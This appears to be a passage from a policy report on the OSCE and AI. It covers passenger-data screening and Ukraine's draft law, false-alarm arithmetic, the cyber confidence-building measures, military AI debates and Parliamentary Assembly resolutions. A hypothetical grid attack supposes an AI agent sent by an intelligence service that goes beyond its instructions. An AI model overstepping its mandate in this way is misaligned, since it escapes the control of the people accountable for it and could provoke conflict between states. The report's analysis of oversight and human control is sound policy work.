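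ODIHR also trains police to avoid racial profiling, which matters more when software recommends whom to stop. In 2025 it ran two advanced counter-terrorism courses for 29 officials from police forces, prosecution services and other agencies. The courses covered intelligence handling, arrest and investigative techniques that comply with human rights. Officers with this training may be more willing to question software recommendations, but 29 officials is a small number for an organization of 57 states.

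### New technology at the border

ODIHR's *Border Management and Human Rights* (2021) is its main guidance on border technology in counter-terrorism and migration. ODIHR accepts that states have a legitimate interest in controlling their borders (Pingen, 2022, *OSCE Makes Recommendations on Use of New Technologies for Border Management*), but it is concerned that border officials already have wide discretion and little oversight. According to the summary on Statewatch's *Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe* page, new technology increases the risk of abuse, and private companies play a large part in developing and using it. Refugees are among the people who could be harmed most, and ODIHR says states should not use the results of passenger screening to deny people safe and effective ways to seek asylum.

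The OSCE also helps governments introduce some of this technology through its Transnational Threats Department, which is part of the Secretariat in Vienna and works on terrorism, border security and other cross-border threats. At the 2016 Ministerial Council in Hamburg, the participating States committed to setting up systems for advance passenger information (API) and asked OSCE bodies to help. According to an OSCE seminar notice, UN Security Council Resolution 2396 of December 2017 requires states to collect both API and passenger name records (PNR), and to develop systems for biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images.

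The department holds national workshops, assesses what technical help states need and looks for donors, according to the OSCE's *Overview of the use of Advance Passenger Information (API)*. It also organizes a yearly seminar with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. At the November 2025 seminar, over 100 experts discussed how to use AI responsibly, according to the OSCE's *Ninth annual Passenger Data Seminar focuses on strengthening data protection*.

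### One passenger's data

Anna, an invented traveller, is flying to a country whose system follows Ukraine's draft law with the changes that ODIHR recommended. Her data would take this route:

1. Anna books through a travel agency. The airline stores her name, route, contact details and payment information as a PNR. Nobody has verified these details.
2. At check-in, the airline takes data from her passport and adds the flight information. This is her API.
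3. The airline sends both through a "single window", one electronic entry point for all the authorities. The API goes to the border agencies and the PNR to a special office, the Passenger Information Unit.
4. The unit deletes anything it may not keep. If Anna ordered a kosher meal or asked for an oxygen tank, the record could reveal her religion or health.
5. Software compares her PNR with police databases and with criteria that the unit has set in advance, such as a suspicious pattern of travel.
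6. If the software finds a match, an officer reviews it. The officer may pass it to the police only if there is a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
7. The unit keeps the PNR for six months, or for up to five years if there is a specific, objective reason. Except in an emergency, police who want it later need approval from a court or an independent authority.

AI could be most useful at the fifth step, where it might find suspicious patterns that no analyst had thought of. In June 2022, however, the EU's Court of Justice banned machine learning for this purpose, according to EU Reporter's *Use of airline passenger data must be limited, top EU court says*. The criteria must be set in advance, so a system that changes them as it learns would break the rule. The judgment does not bind the 30 participating States outside the EU, although Ukraine is aligning its law with the EU's.

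Passenger data can also help investigators find human traffickers. A victim may travel under her own name, while the payment details identify the person who bought her ticket. But a system that flags her journey may also make her look like a suspect, and ODIHR lists trafficking victims among the people such screening could harm.

### Why a low error rate still flags many innocent people

Suppose a system screens one million passengers, of whom ten are real targets, and flags nine of the ten. The table shows how many innocent people it would also flag at different error rates. All the numbers are invented.

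| Innocent passengers flagged by mistake | Innocent people flagged | Real targets flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9 | 8 percent |

In the middle row, the system wrongly flags one innocent passenger in 1,000. Since 999,990 passengers are innocent, it flags about 1,000 of them along with the nine targets. The chance that a flagged person is a target is therefore 9 in 1,009, or less than 1 percent. Airlines worldwide carried 4.5 billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2019, and the same error rate would have produced about 4.5 million false alarms.

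The risk depends on what the software looks for. A match with the number of a stolen passport is much stronger evidence than an unusual route. Human review can remove many false alarms, but officers who see hundreds of them may start to miss the real cases. They may also trust the computer too much, which ODIHR calls automation bias, citing studies which found that people generally trust machines more than other people. Officers should therefore have clear criteria for rejecting a match, as ODIHR recommends for Ukraine.

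### Promoting the systems and warning about them

The OSCE's two roles overlapped closely in Ukraine. The organization's support programme there helped the Security Service of Ukraine and other agencies develop the draft law. In September 2024 the Security Service asked ODIHR to review it. ODIHR invited the Secretariat's border unit to contribute and published its opinion in June 2025.

ODIHR found serious gaps in a draft that another part of the OSCE had helped produce. One stated purpose, combating the "movement of persons involved in terrorist activities", was so vague that the authorities might use passenger name records (PNR) for general immigration control. The draft did not name the agencies that could receive the data or limit the system to crimes linked to air travel. ODIHR wanted independent oversight with full access to the data and the screening criteria. It also recommended that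 Ukraine check another country's human rights record before sharing passenger data with it.

The OSCE holds that states can have both security and rights if they build in safeguards. The Vienna seminar combined technical advice with sessions on privacy, and ODIHR said its changes would help Ukraine balance security and rights. According to the programme on World Border Congress' *UNOCT/CT Workshop* page, UN officials at an April 2026 workshop spoke on how passenger data duties fit with human rights law, and an OSCE border official presented a working group for Eastern Europe and Central Asia as a model for regional co-operation.

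This approach covers how to run a screening system, but not whether a state should have one. ODIHR notes that critics question the need to collect data on every passenger, partly because there is little reliable evidence that it works. One critic it cites is a UN special rapporteur who wrote a 2023 paper on the UN programme that helps the OSCE run its seminar. ODIHR then says that whether such systems are necessary is beyond the scope of its opinion.

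That restraint is reasonable because the Security Council has made collection compulsory, so a government without the OSCE's help would still have to build a system, perhaps with fewer safeguards. But necessity is one of ODIHR's tests, and a system that fails it violates privacy however carefully officials handle the data. The OSCE could address the problem by asking the states it helps to publish how many passengers they flag, how many of those turn out to be innocent and how many cases lead to a conviction.

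## What has the OSCE agreed on AI in cyber security and war?

The participating States have two agreements that could help in a crisis involving AI, though neither mentions it. One is a list of 16 cyber confidence-building measures, adopted in 2013 and 2016. The other is the Vienna Document of 2011, under which states tell each other about their armed forces and large exercises. The OSCE texts that do address AI in war come from the Parliamentary Assembly and are not binding on governments.

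### The 16 cyber measures

A confidence-building measure is an agreed step that lowers the risk of states misreading one another. The Permanent Council agreed on 11 voluntary measures of this kind for cyber security in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. They refer to "information and communication technologies", a term broad enough to cover an attack by an AI system.

Most of the OSCE's cyber confidence-building measures concern sharing information. States tell each other about their cyber strategies, the threats they see and the agencies responsible. Under measure 3, they can hold consultations when an incident might cause political or military tension. Under measure 8, each state names a contact point, an official or office that other states can reach about a cyber incident. Measure 16 encourages states to report software vulnerabilities, which may matter more if AI finds flaws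 faster than people can fix them.

States added cyber confidence-building measures to the older military ones partly because no country can secure its networks alone, according to a July 2026 podcast from SWP, a Berlin research institute. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, published by interface, argues that regional bodies are useful here because they often bring together both like-minded partners and neighbours on bad terms with each other.

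### After a suspected AI attack

A hypothetical case shows what the measures can do. An electricity company in state A finds an intruder in its control system. The intruder tries hundreds of routes in a few minutes and changes its method after each failure, so investigators suspect an AI agent is running the attack. The traffic comes from servers in state B, a neighbour with which A has poor relations.

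A's contact point calls B's, gives the server addresses and asks B to disconnect the machines and preserve their records. A doesn't have to accuse B's government, which helps because criminals or a third state may have rented the servers. If B's police find the customer that evening, the matter may end there.

If B doesn't answer, or A doesn't believe the answer, A can ask for consultations under measure 3. Diplomats and technical experts from both sides would then go through the evidence. B can refuse to take part. A could still raise the incident in the OSCE's informal working group on cyber security, where the other states would hear about it, but the group can't inspect B's servers or rule on who was responsible.

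AI would make this procedure harder to use. An AI agent could do its damage before the two officials had spoken, so the call might come too late to protect the grid and serve mainly to stop A from retaliating against the wrong target. Intent would also be less clear. If B's intelligence service had sent an agent to collect information and it went beyond its instructions, B could truthfully deny ordering an attack, but A could not tell whether B was lying.

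The contact points depend on officials who know each other and respond when contacted. In October 2026 the OSCE took these officials on a study visit to Zug and Zurich, according to Virtual Routes (2026), a cyber security research and training organization. The visit followed a conference in Zug on keeping cyber incidents from growing into international crises (OSCE, 2026). On 23 November, James Shires, co-director of Virtual Routes, briefed the working group in Vienna on how AI and cyber security affect each other. Because Shires is an outside expert, his briefing did not bind any government, and it did not change the 16 measures.

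### Military AI at the Forum for Security Co-operation

OSCE states discussed military AI informally between 2014 and 2021 and formally from 2019 to 2021, according to *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025). The formal talks, held in the Parliamentary Assembly and the Forum for Security Co-operation, included the question of whether to update the Vienna Document.

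Armenia put "new generation warfare" on the Forum's agenda in May 2021, six months after it lost a war in which Azerbaijan made heavy use of drones. The term means non-nuclear war fought from a distance with high-precision weapons (OSCE, 2021). One speaker proposed that states tell each other how they use AI in their armed forces.

Spain, as the Forum's chair, returned to the subject on 26 February 2025 with a session on the responsible military use of new technologies. The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) called for principles, norms and regulations. The EU wanted humans to make decisions on the use of force and remain accountable for them. It also backed a "two-tier approach" to autonomous weapons, under which states would give up those that cannot comply with international law and regulate the rest.

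Russia objected to the Forum holding the discussion. Speaking for Russia, Zhdanova (2025) said in *Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies* that the subject had "absolutely no relevance" for the Forum and that the Forum lacked the expertise to discuss it. She argued that talks in Vienna would undermine the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and suspected European states of wanting to settle the outcome of the Geneva talks in advance. She said one session was enough and any attempt to put the subject back on the agenda would fail to gain consensus.

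The Geneva group has an advantage over the OSCE because it includes military powers from outside the region. But it deals with the law on a class of weapons, while the Forum could take up a different problem, such as what one army should tell its neighbour when an autonomous drone crosses the border.

The two sides were closer on substance than their argument over venue suggests. Zhdanova agreed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons and that humans must keep control of AI weapons. But she saw no reason for new bans and argued that such weapons might make fewer errors than human operators. She also wanted each state to choose its own form of control, so a text on human control that both sides could accept would probably leave control largely undefined.

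The United States reopened the subject on 22 April 2026. Its chargé d'affaires, Kate Rebholz, said that drones, AI and cyber capabilities were changing how wars are fought, and that the Forum should begin to consider how to manage the risks, according to the *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026), which the United States Mission to the OSCE published. Two weeks later another American diplomat, Dave Haugen, was more cautious. He told the Forum that work on modernizing the Vienna Document would include emerging technologies "when the time is right", and stressed that conventional forces remained central to modern war (United States Mission to the OSCE).

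Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway asked the Forum at Lugano in December to develop voluntary measures against unintended military escalation and report proposals during 2027. EconoTimes' *Switzerland, United Kingdom and Norway Ask OSCE Forum to Map Politico-Military Risks* (2026) presents the request as a response to technological change in general. The Forum has its own chair, which changes every few months, so it might be able to start this work even if the OSCE has no Chair in January. The Forum has no known decision on military AI, and Russia's 2025 statement suggests that a proposal for one would fail.

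### What the Vienna Document counts

The Vienna Document is the OSCE's main agreement on military transparency. Each year states exchange data on their forces, major weapons and defence plans. They must also announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and, above a higher threshold, invite observers. An exercise triggers the duty if it reaches any one of the figures in a column.

| Forces in one exercise | States must give notice from | States must invite observers from |
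|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Large artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a sea landing or parachute drop | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Each state must accept up to three inspections a year. If a neighbour sees unusual troop movements, it can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply.

States found ways around these rules long before 2022. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the threshold for inviting observers, while NATO governments suspected a much larger number. States also do not have to give advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved. In February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activities to ask about the Russian forces near its border. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had not answered, and Russia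 invaded less than two weeks later.

Russia stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023, but many other states still exchange data and inspect one another. In a December 2025 SWP paper, Nadja Douglas treats such reporting as a good indicator of how far states still accept common rules. By that standard, the document works best among governments that have little reason to fear each other.

The thresholds are also poorly suited to AI, since a unit of 500 soldiers could launch thousands of autonomous drones without reaching any threshold. Miotto notes that the document does not cover warships or nuclear command systems. Its inspection zone also leaves out North America and Russia east of the Urals, so the United States and Russia could test AI weapons on their own territory outside the zone without telling anyone.

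### Proposals to extend the measures to AI

Speaking in 2021, Vestner proposed that states share information about which tasks they give to AI, how they fit it into the chain of command, and how they ensure human control and suitable data (*The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty*, 2021). He thought it was too early to design full confidence-building measures because nobody yet knew how AI would affect security in the region. In a 2022 essay for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Anna Nadibaidze proposed a commitment to control weaponized AI, but observed that states had so far been reluctant to use the OSCE for this.

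Miotto has the most detailed plan. He doesn't expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon, so he wants them to apply parts of it to AI voluntarily. They would add AI to the defence plans they already exchange, including research budgets and new doctrines, and discuss the plans at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine. The document requires a state that introduces a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the others, and he would apply this rule to weapons with AI. States would also use the document's contact points after accidents and keep a shared record of where each accident happened, what equipment was involved and what went wrong.

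The table compares these ideas with two others that are not on his list, advance notice of tests and the marking of autonomous vehicles.

| Measure | What a state would provide | What other states could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of plans | AI budgets, purchases and doctrine | Large purchases, but not what the software does |
| Exchange of review procedures | How it approves a system and who controls it | The written rules, but hardly whether staff follow them |
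| Hotline | A quick explanation after an accident | Where a drone flew, but rarely why |
| Demonstration | A new weapon in use | What it does that day |
| Notice of tests | Time and place of a field trial | The trial, but not tests in a computer simulation |
| Marking | A sign or signal that a vehicle steers itself | The mark, but not whether it is accurate |

### Can anyone inspect software?

The last column shows the main objection. An inspector can count 250 tanks, and a state can't easily hide or double them overnight. But a state can copy a new targeting program onto 1,000 drones overnight without changing how they look. Even an inspector with access to the program might learn little, since experts disagree about how to test whether a military AI system will behave as its designers intended. Few states would grant that access, because an enemy could use it to learn where the system fails.

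Miotto accepts most of this and proposes measures that don't require access to the software. If a state sends AI-guided surveillance drones to its border, he argues, the neighbour will care more about why they are there than about how well they navigate. The state can explain their purpose without revealing its code. It may even want to demonstrate a new armoured vehicle that plans its own route, since a demonstration can deter an enemy as well as reassure it. He cites the 16 cyber measures as a precedent. Cyber weapons are also software, and states that distrust each other still agreed to exchange information about their doctrines and organization.

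This works well against the danger of misread intentions, but less well where the software itself is the danger. A neighbouring state that has watched a vehicle drive itself around a test track still doesn't know whether the next update will let the vehicle choose targets. The cyber precedent is only partly encouraging, because Russia joined the consensus on those measures in 2013 and 2016, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

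The objection applies least to hotlines because they don't require anyone to verify the software. In Miotto's example, the navigation system of an AI-powered drone fails and the drone drifts into a rival's airspace. The rival could mistake this for an attack. If the state operating the drone called within minutes, gave its last known course and offered to let the rival bring it down, the rival would have a reason to wait. A state could also use the call to disguise a deliberate probe as a fault, but that excuse would become less believable after a few uses.

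Marking would be much less reliable. It might help in peacetime, for instance by showing a ship's crew that an approaching boat has nobody on board to answer the radio. In a war it would help the enemy. An operator could also switch a drone from remote control to autonomy in flight.

### What parliamentarians have recommended

The Parliamentary Assembly has dealt with AI in four yearly declarations in a row. In Vancouver in 2023, it called for parliamentarians to be trained in coding and AI so that they could oversee governments better. In Bucharest in 2024, it addressed risks including autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI-driven disinformation, and urged states to regulate AI on the basis of human rights. It also adopted a resolution on AI and the fight against terrorism. The 2025 Porto Declaration included recommendations on AI and the misuse of technology, according to the Armenian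 newspaper Aravot (2025).

The fullest text so far is the resolution on AI governance that the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly adopted in The Hague in July 2026. It deals with civilian life:

- **Work and public services:** employers should be open about decisions they make with AI, and public bodies should keep AI systems under oversight and tell people how they work.
- **Generative AI:** states should regulate the sources of training data, require consent procedures and make clear which content comes from AI.
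- **Groups at risk:** services should suit older people, and states should address deepfakes and online harassment aimed at women.
- **Environment:** governments should assess how much energy and other resources AI uses.

The most demanding recommendation in the Assembly's resolution is that national human rights institutions, which are independent public bodies such as an ombudsman's office, should have access to the information they need about AI systems, including documents that private companies hold. An ombudsman could then ask a software firm why its program had rejected certain benefit claims. However, the resolution leaves the extent of this access to national law, so a government could formally comply while changing little.

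The Assembly also "proposes considering" an ad hoc committee on AI, which would compare national laws, share good practice and hold regular discussions among members. The proposal is cautiously worded and sets no date. A committee would still improve on the present arrangement, in which the work depends on one parliamentarian with other duties.

### A human chain of command

The declaration in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *The Hague Declaration and Resolutions* (2026) calls on states to keep military AI accountable through "a responsible human chain of command and control". It also calls for legal review, training, rigorous testing, and safeguards against civilian harm, bias and misuse. The resolution, adopted at the same session, makes no recommendation on military AI.

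A chain of command means that an identifiable officer answers for what a system does. If an autonomous drone hit an ambulance, investigators should be able to find out who approved the system, who sent it on the mission and who could have stopped it. The declaration does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander could comply by setting the area, the type of target and the time limit, and letting the drone choose targets within those limits. The EU's demand that humans make decisions on the use of force is stricter, at least as written.

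In a separate paragraph about terrorism and the Middle East, the Assembly asks states to prevent the spread of lethal autonomous weapons "in violation of international obligations". No treaty bans these weapons as a class, so the request does not cover most sales.

### Federica Onori and the force of the texts

Federica Onori, an Italian member of parliament, has been the Assembly's Special Representative on AI since September 2025. She succeeded Tine Novak, a Slovenian parliamentarian. Her task is to study how AI affects security and human rights, promote discussion among parliaments and track policy. She has no inspectors and no authority over governments or companies.

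Onori began by finding out who in the OSCE was already working on AI. In January 2026 she spent two days in Vienna meeting the media Representative, the Conflict Prevention Centre, the counter-terrorism unit and others, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance* (2026). One aim was to avoid duplicating work. They discussed joint events on emerging technologies and on calming disputes in cyberspace. Onori argued that AI can multiply risks in a conflict but, under proper governance, can also help with early warning and confidence-building.

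At the Assembly's winter meeting in February, she told members that AI was already affecting the war in Ukraine through disinformation, surveillance, targeting and military decision-making (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2026). She has also met Ukrainian experts on AI and national resilience, and been in contact with the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the Council of Europe's assembly.

In the preamble, members "offer" the views in the Hague declaration to the ministers, who have no duty to reply. Russia's parliament suspended its participation in the Assembly in July 2024, so the Assembly can pass a proposal without Russian votes, but Russia can still veto it in the Forum.

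Members have more influence at home, where they vote on defence budgets and can ask a minister who is allowed to deploy an autonomous weapon and who can switch it off. Whether they use these powers is up to them. Unlike a resolution on cross-border repression from the same session, the AI resolution does not call for one of the Assembly's representatives to report every year on how states have carried it out.
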